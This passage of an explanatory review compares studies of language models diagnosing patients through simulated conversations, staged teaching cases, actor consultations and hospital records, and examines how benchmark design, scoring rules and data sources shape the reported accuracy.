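The split is rough. The summarizing model saw only the patient's side of the conversation, so a bare "no" appeared without the question it answered. The summaries may also have left out facts that GPT-4 did obtain. They kept the patient's everyday wording, so some of the 0.151 may reflect the difficulty of turning plain descriptions into medical terms, which also lowered the scores of weaker human candidates on the NBME's kidney question.

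The third reason is that some vignettes include examination findings and laboratory results, but the instructions told GPT-4 to ask only about the history (the patient's account of present symptoms and past illness). Dermatologists read 45 of the GPT-4 conversations and judged that it had obtained all the relevant history in 71% of them. Much of what it lacked may therefore have been findings it was not told to ask for. A doctor with the same instructions would lose points too, but no doctors held these conversations. Dermatologists answered only the skin vignettes, scoring 86% with answer options and 87% without.

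With answer options, GPT-4 got 52% of cases right from the patient's first message alone. The full vignette raised its accuracy by 30 points, while asking its own questions raised it by about 11. Without options, the gains were 35 and 13 points. In both formats, asking questions gave GPT-4 only about a third of the improvement that the full vignette did.

### MedRoundsQA and a comparison with residents

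In September 2026, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues repeated the exercise in *MedRoundsQA* with fifteen newer models and 1,387 cases. Nearly half of the cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the rest from MedQA and MedMCQA. GPT-4o sorted the facts of each case into a standard record with 24 fields, and three resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) corrected the result. Each case could then appear as an exam question with answer options, the same question without options, or a standard record.

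Removing the options lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 points, and changing the question into a standard record lowered it by a few more. Replacing the record with a conversation lowered it by another 13 to 39 points. Kimi-K2.5, the best model in both settings, fell from 72% on the records to 42% in conversation. GPT-4o fell from 67% to 32% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64% to 25%. Microsoft's Phi-4 dropped the least, but it scored only 33% on the records and so had less room to fall. The newest of the fifteen models date from early 2026, and none is a current flagship.

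The researchers read 943 consultations that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive. A doctor who suspects heart failure, for example, would ask whether the patient gets breathless lying flat. In another 13%, the model gave a broad diagnosis when the facts supported a specific disease.

The most common fault was hedging, which appeared in 40% of the errors. The model offered alternatives or recommended further tests instead of naming one disease, even when the reviewers thought it had enough evidence. Some of these answers were errors only because the benchmark counts hedging as wrong. In a clinic, it can be good to give a probable diagnosis, a possible alternative and a test to distinguish them.

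Mohamed and colleagues also report that models "stop early" in most conversations, meaning before the 20-turn limit. This is a weak criticism, because accuracy mostly leveled off after 6 to 12 turns and the human doctors stopped sooner than the models. Asking about more things did not reliably improve accuracy either. Kimi-K2.5 obtained only 14% of the facts on record but had the highest accuracy, while HuatuoGPT obtained 37% and scored six points lower.

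The human comparison used 60 difficult cases. Three residents questioned the same simulated patient through the same interface as five of the models.

| Who questioned the patient | Correct diagnoses | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Three residents | 48% (range 45–52%) | 7.3 |
| Five models | 27% (range 23–32%) | 12.3 |

The residents were nearly twice as accurate as the models and asked fewer questions. This answers the objection to CRAFT-MD that nobody could do well with such a patient. However, the sample is small, and the five models, which did not include Kimi-K2.5, were older or smaller. The comparison also covers only conversations, so it does not show how much more accurate the residents would have been with the complete record.

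### Staged cases and all-or-nothing scoring

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, April 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 published teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case starts with the patient's story and asks for a differential diagnosis, then adds information as it moves on to testing, the final diagnosis and treatment. The questions are "select all that apply". A model that gives a poor differential still receives the later findings.

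In a study by Rao and colleagues, models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. But their failure rates at the differential diagnosis stage often exceeded 80%. The researchers conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" while doctors keep several possibilities open.

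The 80% figure depends heavily on the scoring, which counts any answer that is not fully correct as a failure, even if it misses only one condition or includes one too many. Small error rates add up, as they did on the Polish questions that asked for every true statement. A model that judges each of ten conditions correctly 85% of the time gets the whole list right only about 20% of the time. In the paper, average accuracy across all questions was between 81% and 90%, and in a regression, differential-diagnosis questions scored only 8 points below questions about tests. Those figures are compatible with an 80% failure rate only if many of the failed lists were mostly right. The press release describes the failures more loosely, as failures to produce an "appropriate" differential.

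The failure rate also cannot show that models settle on one answer too soon, since a list that is too long fails as well.

Rao and colleagues summarize each model's performance in a score called PrIME-LLM. They plot its accuracy in five areas (differential diagnosis, testing, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous questions) on the five spokes of a radar chart, join the points and divide the area of the shape by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies, in order around the chart, are *a*₁ to *a*₅, the score is

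(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5.

The researchers used an area as the score because it rewards balanced performance, and they note that it separates the models more widely than average accuracy does. But for a model with the same accuracy *a* in every category, the formula reduces to *a*². Squaring the observed range of 81% to 90% gives 0.66 to 0.81, close to the reported scores of 0.64 to 0.78. Most of the extra separation therefore comes from squaring. The two measures rank the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.98).

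The team left optional reasoning settings off and gave the models no search or other tools, which may have lowered the models' scores. The cases are public, which could have raised them. No doctors took the test, so nobody knows how many would have selected every list perfectly.

*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) uses harder material, 188 real respiratory cases with 1,455 medical images. The model receives the first presentation, then examination results, then later confirming evidence. At each of the first two stages, it must give a differential diagnosis and a plan for further tests.

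GPT-5.5 scored 30% when it worked through the stages on its own and 88% in the best condition, but this 58-point gap does not measure how much staging lowers accuracy. Cao and Chen describe the gap as the difference between stepwise reasoning and full information, although in the best condition the model also received specialists' differential diagnoses and test plans for both stages. Supplying only the specialists' first-stage work raised accuracy to 36%, so nearly all of the gain came with the second set, which the specialists had drawn up after seeing the examination results. A specialist's shortlist at that point may nearly reveal the answer.

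The ranking of the models is also odd. Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, scored 56% on its own, far above GPT-5.5. The two had nearly the same recall, the share of the required items that a model names (62% and 64%). GPT-5.5 probably lost points for naming many extra items alongside the right ones. Consistent with this, Cao and Chen report that models often make their lists too long and then fail to shorten them when new evidence arrives, which is the opposite of settling on one answer too early.

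The researchers' remedy is a checklist for each disease that lists the evidence that should be present, the conditions that resemble the disease and the tests needed to tell them apart. Without the checklists, GPT-5.5 scored 0.80 for its first list of hypotheses but only 0.36 for revising the list. With them, it scored 0.88 and 0.68. Much of the weakness in revision seems to be a failure to apply knowledge systematically, which a checklist can partly correct.

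The two staged studies disagree about where models are weak. Rao and colleagues found that models did worst on the opening differential diagnosis, while GPT-5.5 did well on it in the respiratory cases. A low score at the start of a case also does not mean that doctors would do better. In a 2026 study of emergency cases summarized by epocrates, a model's lead over physicians was largest at triage, when the least information was available.

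### AMIE and patient actors

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system for medical conversation. Its developers test it with a version of the *objective structured clinical examination* (OSCE), in which medical students interview actors trained to play particular patients. In the AMIE studies, the actors consult both AMIE and primary care physicians, and other doctors rate the results.

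The first study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), used 149 scenarios and typed chat. Specialists rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 24 of 26. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues). In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), the actors also uploaded skin photographs, laboratory reports and heart tracings to the chat.

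Diagnosis is only part of a doctor's work. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AMIE would adjust its treatment plan over three visits as symptoms changed, test results came back and treatments worked or failed. The study compared AMIE with 21 physicians on 100 scenarios from five specialties. Some of the scripted patients had several diseases or did not share everything truthfully. AMIE and the physicians could consult the same 627 clinical guidelines.

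AMIE's management plans were at least as good as the physicians' overall. After the first visit, specialists judged 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate, against 74% of the physicians'. The difference was no longer statistically significant at the later visits. AMIE's clearest lead was in the precision of its treatment recommendations, 94% of which were precise enough at the first visit, against 67% of the physicians'. Part of that lead may come from the paperwork. After each visit, AMIE generated its questionnaire answers automatically, while the physicians filled in the long form by hand and could save time by leaving out details such as doses.

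The study appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary, covers it alongside MIRA, a separate agent whose developers tested it on emergency department cases.

Nagda, Lee and colleagues (August 2026) moved the comparison to video in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*. Fifteen actors played each of 100 new scenarios three times, once with AMIE on video, once with AMIE in text chat and once with a physician on video. The physicians could see and hear the patients but kept their own cameras off because AMIE has no face. AMIE on video put the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases, and the physicians did so in 77%. On checklists written for each case, AMIE earned 83% of the points on video and 75% by text, while the physicians earned 68%. Consultations lasted about nine minutes with both AMIE and the physicians.

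The biggest difference was in physical examination. AMIE routinely asked patients to press on their abdomen or move a sore joint in front of the camera, whereas the physicians mostly relied on questions. On the examination part of the checklists, AMIE scored 74% and the physicians 47%. The history-taking scores were closer, at 86% and 78%. AMIE also made mistakes that a person in the room would probably have caught. In one consultation, the patient demonstrated the wrong knee and AMIE did not detect the error.

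### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree partly because they make different comparisons. CRAFT-MD and MedRoundsQA measure the format gap by comparing a model in conversation with the same model given the complete case. The AMIE studies compare AMIE with doctors in the same kind of conversation and do not report how it would have performed if given the complete case. A system could lose 20 points by having to ask questions and still outperform doctors who lose more. Only MedRoundsQA compares ordinary models with doctors in conversation, and the doctors did far better on the 60 cases used for this comparison.

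The systems also differ. CRAFT-MD used general-purpose models with a short prompt, one-line questions and no room to explain. AMIE has separate parts for talking and planning, and for the disease-management study its developers had also trained the talking part on simulated consultations. The video version uses general Gemini models, with one part that replies quickly while another updates a list of possible diagnoses and questions still to ask. When Nagda and colleagues tested this arrangement in 20 automated consultations, the full system scored 87% on the case checklists and the talking part alone scored 71%. The talking part has little time to reason, so a planner would add less to a strong model that can think before each question. The result still shows that a large share of performance in conversation can come from the system around a model.

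The standard objection to the AMIE results was long that the physicians had to use text chat. Doctors are used to talking, and typing slows them down and keeps them from seeing the patient. The video study weakens this objection, since AMIE kept its lead when the physicians could see and hear the patient, and even its text version scored higher than they did on the checklists. The main study had no group of physicians who typed, so it does not show how much typing had lowered their performance in the earlier studies. Many doctors are also unfamiliar with examining patients by video because they normally do it in person.

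Case difficulty also matters. The physicians in the video study included the right diagnosis in their top three in 90% of cases, and Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that scores on such scenarios are approaching the maximum. The residents in MedRoundsQA solved fewer than half of their cases, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult. The actors' scenarios were also written for remote consultations, so the patient can report or demonstrate most of the relevant information, whereas an exam vignette may depend on a biopsy or blood test result that questioning the patient cannot provide.

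Finally, the scoring rules reward different behavior. MedRoundsQA and CRAFT-MD allow only one diagnosis per answer. The AMIE studies collect a ranked list, and specialists also give credit for sensible tests, clear explanations and arrangements for follow-up. Counting any of the top three diagnoses as correct, instead of only the first, raised the physicians' accuracy in the video study by 13 points and AMIE's by 7. A model that names two possible diseases and recommends the test to distinguish them would score zero in CRAFT-MD but might do well in an OSCE.

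These differences all favor AMIE, and no study has varied them one at a time. To separate their effects, a study would need to test the same current model on the same cases with and without a planner, under both scoring rules, alongside doctors. Google ran the AMIE studies itself, so replication by an outside team would be more useful than another set of scenarios.

### What a simulated patient leaves out

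Most checks on simulated patients test whether they keep to the script. The dermatologists who read the CRAFT-MD conversations looked for invented symptoms, incomplete answers and medical jargon. Mohamed and colleagues chose their patient model by testing three candidates in 100 conversations each, checking whether each one answered from the record, admitted when it did not know, and said "no" to any symptom that the record did not mention. They also swapped the patient model while keeping GPT-4o as the doctor, and accuracy changed by no more than two points. The choice among these three models therefore hardly matters, but because all three followed the same rules, the result does not show that any of them resembles a real patient.

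The rule about unmentioned symptoms can produce false answers, because a short vignette leaves out many symptoms that a real patient with the disease would have. A doctor model may ask a good question about one of them and be wrongly told "no". Johri and colleagues found that their patient agent also sometimes denied symptoms outside the vignette, and they warn that this may make the tested models look worse than they are.

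In other respects a simulated patient is too helpful. It has a list of relevant facts chosen by an examiner and gives the right one when asked. In the invented case of the woman with headache and jaw pain, a patient agent working from the exam version would report five minutes of lost vision as soon as the model asked about her eyes. The woman herself thinks she needs new glasses and might say only that her sight has been getting worse. The model would then have to recognize that this answer is vague and ask again.

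Mohamed and colleagues tried to add some of this difficulty by giving the same case to simulated patients who spoke differently. Accuracy was 7 to 8 points lower for the least educated patient than for the most educated one. Broken language also lowered it, while emotional tone made little difference. In one heart-failure case, a patient who talked about eating too much salt led the model toward stomach complaints, while one who mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling led it to the right diagnosis. Because the underlying record stayed the same, these drops come from how the patient talked, not from harder cases. According to the researchers, earlier simulations such as AgentClinic (2024) could not separate the two because they varied the patients from case to case. But a language model was imitating how less educated people talk, and nobody has shown that real patients would produce the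 same drops.

Human actors can hesitate, misunderstand a question or point to the wrong place, which makes them more realistic than a patient agent. But they still work from a script and can portray only conditions that can be acted. The video study therefore left out skin diseases, and it also excluded children and any examination that would invade privacy. Its actors were aged 20 to 75, and Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that too few were older to represent diseases of old age properly. Such omissions can hide a system's weaknesses. In separate tests with video clips, AMIE scored 3% on recognizing nystagmus, a rapid involuntary movement of the eyes, and 24% on tremor.

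An actor also has nothing at stake, whereas real patients may hold back out of embarrassment or fear. The same paper cites evidence that people describe their symptoms less well when they believe they are talking to a chatbot. An actor with a script has less reason to do either. To check a simulation against reality, researchers have to compare its results with those of human users on the same cases. Bean and colleagues (2026) did this in a randomized trial with members of the public, and the simulated users did not predict how the human users fared.

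## Tests on hospital records

Researchers can also test models on the stored records of real patients. Unlike the cases written for actors and simulated patients, these were not designed to have one defensible answer. Language models did badly on such records in 2024. By 2026 they did well, and in two studies they diagnosed more patients correctly than doctors who worked from the same material.

### 2,400 patients with abdominal pain

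*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called MIMIC-CDM, for "clinical decision making". It uses the records of 2,400 people who came to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain and turned out to have appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The records come from MIMIC-IV, a research database with the de-identified records of almost 300,000 patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

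The model first receives the history of present illness, a doctor's written account of how the symptoms developed. It writes out its reasoning, then either commits to a diagnosis and treatment or requests more information. A request for a physical examination returns all the findings the doctor recorded. For laboratory tests, the model must name specific tests and receives only those results. For a scan, it must specify a body region and a method, such as an ultrasound of the abdomen, and it receives the radiologist's description. If the hospital never did the test, the model is told that no result is available and has to try something else.

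Many of the unedited records revealed the diagnosis, so Hager and colleagues excluded patients whose history already named the disease, removed the radiologists' conclusions, and replaced any remaining mention of the diagnosis with underscores.

They also made a full-information version, which presents the history, examination, relevant laboratory results and abdominal scans all at once. Because both versions use the same patients, the difference between them fairly directly measures how much a model's score drops when it has to gather the information itself. The score of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released in 2023, fell from 58.8% with full information to 45.5% without it. Two other models built on Llama 2 had similar drops, OASST from 67.8% to 54.9% and WizardLM from 65.1% to 53.9%.

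Poor clinical judgment explains only part of this loss. WizardLM requested a physical examination in just 64% of cases, which is a clinical mistake. But the models also requested nonexistent tools about once every two to five patients, and a model that cannot use the ordering system will miss results for reasons unrelated to medicine.

Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the patients using the full-information version. The three German residents averaged 87.5%, and the senior American physician scored 92.5%. The five models compared with them, two of them specialized in medicine, scored 16 to 25 percentage points below the doctors' average. Most models matched the doctors on appendicitis but not on the other diseases. Meditron, one of the medical models, usually diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder as "gallstones" and did not mention the inflammation. Since the doctors did not have to request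 any information, it is unknown how much lower they would have scored on the interactive version.

### Failures of the Llama 2 models

Some of the errors were more basic than a wrong diagnosis. The researchers gave the models laboratory results with their normal ranges and asked whether each result was low, normal or high, which only requires comparing numbers. Llama 2 Chat recognized 26.5% of the low results and 50.1% of the high ones. OASST, the best of the three models, recognized 70.2% and 77.2%.

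Adding relevant information often made the models less accurate. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis was 21.6 percentage points higher when it received only the history and the laboratory results than when it received everything. Its accuracy on cholecystitis was 18.5 points higher with only the history and the scans. A doctor could not use this to improve the model's diagnoses, because choosing which results to hide requires already suspecting the right disease. Rearranging the examination, laboratory results and scans also changed Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. WizardLM's accuracy on cholecystitis fell by 10.6 points when the instructions referred to the "main" diagnosis instead of the "final" one.

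One cause was that the models could take in only 4,096 tokens at a time, or about 2,400 words. The median patient record that Steinkamp and colleagues measured was nearly twice as long. In the full-information version, the average case took up half of this limit and the longest was several times over it, so the models often had to summarize results before they could continue.

Hager and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready to make clinical decisions on their own. But the privacy rules in MIMIC-IV's data-use agreement barred them from sending records to outside companies' servers, which excluded GPT-4 and Google's Med-PaLM. They could use only downloadable models that could read at least 4,096 tokens. They pointed out that some Llama 2 models matched ChatGPT on medical exams, but GPT-4 was well ahead of ChatGPT by then, so the study probably understated what the best models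 of its time could do.

### The same database in 2026

Several members of the same group used the database again with newer models. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) converted 300,720 discharge summaries (the reports doctors write when a patient leaves the hospital) into structured tables. They used these to build a test with 10,000 patients and 19 conditions, including heart attack, pneumonia and blood clots in the lungs.

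The new test gives the model less information at the start than the old one did. The model gets only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, so it has to request even the history. It must also name the part of the body to examine, whereas the old test returned the whole examination. After ten rounds of requests, it has to give a diagnosis.

| Model | Full information, four diseases | Gathering its own information, 19 conditions |
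|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 90.4% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 87.4% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 82.0% | 51.3% |

These results are for models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. More reasoning raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 84.2% on the second test and lowered Qwen3.6 to 82.6%.

The first column shows the progress most clearly because it repeats the full-information test of 2024. The best Llama 2 model scored 67.8% on that test. Qwen3.5 2B, with about one thirty-fifth as many parameters, scores 82.0%, and the larger models score roughly 89%, which was the four doctors' average on their 80 patients. This comparison slightly favors the models, because appendicitis, the easiest of the four diseases to diagnose, made up 40% of the full set but 25% of the doctors' set.

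The two columns cover different patients and diseases, so the difference between them does not isolate the effect of format. The second test also gives the model a list of the 19 possible diagnoses, which the models in 2024 did not have and which provides some of the help that answer options give in an exam. Even so, the results show that models that must gather their own information do not always lose a large share of their accuracy. Qwen3.5 2B's accuracy did collapse in the second test, and 31% of its requests were repetitions or exceeded the limits.

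In newer results, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ordered fewer tests and became more accurate when it reasoned more. For pancreatitis, the share of cases in which it obtained every recommended type of blood test fell from 79% to 47%. This weakens Hager and colleagues' interpretation of missing laboratory tests as a sign that models diagnose too hastily. A model may recognize a disease from the scan and the history without needing the remaining tests. The benchmark scores only the diagnosis, but hospital doctors would still want some of those tests because one group measures how severe the pancreatitis is.

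The models matched their test requests to the illness. Gemini 3.5 Flash asked for an electrocardiogram or a similar test in 99.6% of heart attack cases but in only 2% to 8% of abdominal and skin cases.

### MIRA in a simulated record system

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) is an agent, a model that carries out a task step by step using software tools. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested it in a copy of a hospital record system. MIRA questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, prescribed drugs, scheduled operations and admitted patients. The simulated patient answered only from the real patient's recorded history. MIRA chose from more than 85,000 possible actions, though most of these were codes for medical procedures.

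The 574 cases came from MIMIC-IV and covered eight diseases. Four were in the 2024 test, and the researchers added pneumonia, urinary tract infection, pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) and pancreatic cancer. MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of cases. It did best on appendicitis, at 98.6%, and worst on pneumonia, at 72.4%.

Two groups of doctors worked through 311 of the same cases as MIRA, with the same simulated patient. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of these cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a mixed group of four residents and two board-certified physicians.

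The doctors ordered fewer tests, which probably explains part of their lower score. The board-certified group requested 28% of the blood values in the original record, and MIRA requested 51%. In a hospital, a doctor orders a standard panel and gets a dozen or more values at once. Ferber and colleagues left panels out to make the task harder for the agent, so the doctors and MIRA had to request each value separately. This takes software almost no time, but a person with dozens of cases to finish will skip some values. MIRA's lead was largest in pancreatitis (95% against 79% and 62%), which doctors usually confirm with a blood test for pancreatic enzymes. The lead shows that MIRA is better at using this system, but it is weaker evidence that MIRA reasons better.

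The reviewers made similar criticisms of an earlier version of the paper, in which the agent had a different name. One of them wrote in the *Peer Review File* that the task was "optimized for an AI agent not a human". Another criticized a comparison of drug prescriptions in which the agent scored 94.6% and the doctors 5.1%. Doctors had often written "continue home meds", a normal instruction that was scored as zero matches.

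Ferber and colleagues addressed several of the objections before publication. They added the board-certified group and a physician's review of 56 patients' treatment, which found no serious drug interactions and no prescriptions that conflicted with a recorded allergy. One reviewer had noted that every patient in the test needed admission, so nobody could tell whether the agent would ever send a patient home. The researchers therefore built 80 more cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, about half of them suitable for discharge. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed it and 9 of the 42 who could have gone home.

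In another set of 80 cases, changing the patient's sex lowered MIRA's accuracy by 10 points. The drop was no longer statistically significant after correction for the six variations tested. Ferber and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, but a sample of 80 is too small to dismiss a drop of that size.

The selection of patients is a more serious limitation. The test included only patients whose diagnosis in the emergency department matched their diagnosis at discharge. The researchers wanted to exclude illnesses that became recognizable only later in the hospital stay, which is reasonable when the model sees only the first day's results. But the rule also excluded patients whose emergency doctors were wrong, and a second opinion would be most valuable for them.

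### Seventy-six emergency patients in Boston

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), which epocrates summarized, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues found that a model's lead over physicians was largest at triage. They chose patients at random, rather than by disease, from those Beth Israel Deaconess admitted from the emergency department to a general medical ward or medical intensive care during a two-week period. The final analysis covers 76 people.

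An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the input the model received at each of three stages. The text came from the record without rewriting.

1. At triage, it included age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis.
2. After the emergency physician's evaluation, it included the history, examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the physician's own reasoning.
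3. At admission, it included the ward or intensive care team's history, examination, assessment and plan.

At each stage, OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, the older GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine each wrote a differential diagnosis listing up to five conditions. Two other physicians had already read each patient's whole record, including later visits, and agreed on the final diagnosis. They then scored the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them. A score of 4 or 5 meant that the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

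| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 9 more patients than the first physician and 13 more than the second. By admission its lead over the first physician was only 2 patients. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at the third.

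To hide the source of each list, the researchers reduced it to disease names and spelled out the abbreviations. The blinding mostly worked, since one scoring physician answered "can't tell" when judging the source of 83.6% of the lists and the other did so for 94.4%. However, the first physician guessed the source of the remaining 16.4% and seems to have been right about nearly all of them (15.2% of all the lists). Something in those lists still revealed their source, but there were probably too few of them to produce o1's lead. The two scorers initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists and settled the rest by discussion.

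This result is strong evidence against the claim that models can handle only tidy cases. The researchers did not limit the study to patients with a clear diagnosis or check that each record contained enough information to reach one. The records are also private, so the model is very unlikely to have seen them in training. o1 was two model generations old by the time the study appeared, so current models would probably score higher.

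The study compared o1 with only two physicians, whose scores differed by nine points at the second and third stages, so it cannot show how o1 compares with doctors in general. Both physicians specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and both worked from text alone. The baseline of hundreds of physicians mentioned in the paper's abstract comes from its other experiments, which used composed cases.

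Brodeur and colleagues describe the emergency experiment as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that emergency doctors mainly decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go, and that an accurate diagnosis is often less important. A list of possible diagnoses can also include the right one but omit a more dangerous one that a doctor should rule out first. In a separate experiment with teaching cases, the researchers counted how many of these "cannot-miss" diagnoses were listed at triage. OpenAI's o1-preview listed a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than doctors did.

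An average also doesn't show which patients the model gets wrong. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield said the errors might be concentrated among elderly patients, people who do not speak English, or those with unusual symptoms. With 25 misses at triage, any breakdown by patient group would have been very imprecise.

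The study shows that o1 did better than two doctors with real notes, but it does not measure how much the format of the cases affected o1's score. That would require rewriting the same 76 cases as vignettes and giving the model both versions. The model might have scored higher still with the vignettes.

### Why the staged-case study seems to disagree

In the same month, Rao and colleagues published their study of 21 models on staged teaching cases, in which failure rates for the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. At triage, o1 failed on 33% of the real patients. These percentages measure different things, so the difference doesn't mean that one of the studies is wrong, though news readers could reasonably have thought so.

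The scoring rules account for much of the contrast. After reading the first emergency note about the invented woman with headache and jaw pain, a model might list migraine, giant cell arteritis, tension headache, a jaw-joint disorder and a dental abscess. Brodeur and colleagues would give this list full marks because it contains the right disease. Under Rao and colleagues' all-or-nothing rule, the same list would fail if the answer key included shingles but not the dental abscess. A weakness of the more generous rule is that it doesn't penalize four poor suggestions if the fifth is right.

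The studies also differed in whether they had a physician baseline. In the Boston triage cases, o1 missed the diagnosis 33% of the time, while the two physicians missed it 45% and 50% of the time. Rao and colleagues' 80% has no physician figure for comparison.

Finally, the inputs and the models differed. The Boston triage record included a presumptive diagnosis that the model could adopt or reject, while the teaching cases opened with the patient's story and left the interpretation to the model. Rao and colleagues switched off optional reasoning, whereas o1 reasons before every answer. In both studies, models did better as information accumulated. Researchers could apply both scoring rules to the same lists to find out how much of the remaining contrast comes from scoring.

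### Where records still cause trouble

Models look best at diagnosis. They did much worse at assigning urgency in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026), which tested seven models on the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Emergency physicians had given each patient a level on the five-step Emergency Severity Index, and the models assigned levels from the records.

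The best two models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, matched the physicians' level in 61.7% of cases. Their weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was about 0.47. GPT-5 Instant, a fast version of GPT-5, agreed with the physicians much less.

The models were scored against the decisions of physicians, who could see the patients. Some of the disagreements may therefore be cases in which a model was right, and others may reflect things the physicians saw but nobody wrote down. The result still matters for claims about emergency care, because it covers about 500 times as many patients as the Boston study and the task is closer to what triage staff do. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may agree with physicians more often.

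The tests on Boston records mostly concern the first diagnosis, but hospital doctors also have to change their plans when a treatment fails or a new problem appears. *ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on cases that run from admission to discharge. At every stage, the model recommends examinations, assesses the patient's condition and plans treatment. The 1,275 Chinese cases come from hospital records and cover 3.4 stages of treatment on average. The 5,804 English cases come from published case reports, which are tidier than hospital records.

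HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, averaged 43.4% on the Chinese cases and 47.8% on the English ones, while humans scored 85.0% and 87.5%. GPT-5-mini averaged 46.9% on the English cases. Its treatment plans for the later stages overlapped with the real ones by less than 5%, measured as the share of items in either plan that appear in both.

Some of these figures are hard to believe as measures of medical skill. GPT-5-mini scored 58% on the final diagnosis, while Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model from 2024, scored 64%. Mistral 7B, also small and old, scored within two points of GPT-5-mini overall. The measure used for the final diagnosis penalizes extra items, so a thorough answer can score lower than a short one. For recommended examinations, the main measure is recall, which a model can raise by ordering every examination. The high human scores suggest that the gap is partly real, provided that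 Hou and colleagues scored people and models in the same way. But they tested no flagship model, and their filters removed patients who died, so the results are weak evidence of how the best current systems would manage a patient who keeps getting worse.

### Privacy rules and the choice of models

Privacy rules no longer exclude commercial models altogether. Schwethelm and colleagues ran Gemini on MIMIC-IV records through a Google cloud service that stores none of the data, and Brodeur and colleagues used o1 through a private connection on Microsoft's cloud. Another solution is to keep the data inside the hospital. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (2026) adapts MIRA's design to run entirely on local computers and tests it partly on MIMIC-IV cases.

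These arrangements take time, and the models tested on hospital records still lag behind the newest releases. Anyone can run a new model on MedQA within hours of its release. The studies of hospital records published in 2026 used o1, GPT-5-era models, or cheaper and smaller systems, while the current flagship models were already being tested on exam questions.

Approved researchers can obtain MIMIC-IV and repeat the tests that use it, but developers may also have trained their models on it. Ferber and colleagues think this is unlikely because access requires registration, but they cannot rule it out and suggest treating MIRA's scores as a possible upper bound. There is almost no risk that a model was trained on the records of the 76 emergency patients, but the hospital cannot release them for privacy reasons, so no outside team can check the scoring or test a newer model on the same patients.

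MIMIC-IV and the 76 emergency patients both come from Beth Israel Deaconess, so the 2024 test, its successor, MIRA and the *Science* study all depend on one teaching hospital's patients, laboratory routines and note-writing habits. Their consistent results therefore show mainly that the finding holds in Boston, and are weaker evidence that it generalizes than four studies would normally provide. The two studies that used records from Greece and China were less favorable.

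### Notes that clinicians have already filtered

In every test described here, a clinician has done some of the work before the model sees the case. Patients often describe their problems in no particular order. The doctor asks questions, decides which answers matter, translates them into medical terms and writes a note. A model that reads the note benefits from that work.

The writer of a discharge summary knows how the case ended and filters the facts again with that in mind. In the invented case, the first emergency note recorded "Jaw pain, ?TMJ" and no trouble with vision. A summary written after treatment for giant cell arteritis would probably begin with three weeks of headache at the temple, jaw pain on chewing and a brief loss of sight. It would leave out the dentist's appointment and the new glasses. The case would then be almost as clear as it is in the exam question.

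MIMIC-CDM, its successor and MIRA all take the patient's history from discharge summaries, which doctors write in hindsight. Even when the name of the disease is removed, the choice of symptoms still points toward the diagnosis. Schwethelm and colleagues acknowledge that such summaries may leave out distracting observations, competing explanations and the doctors' uncertainty at the time.

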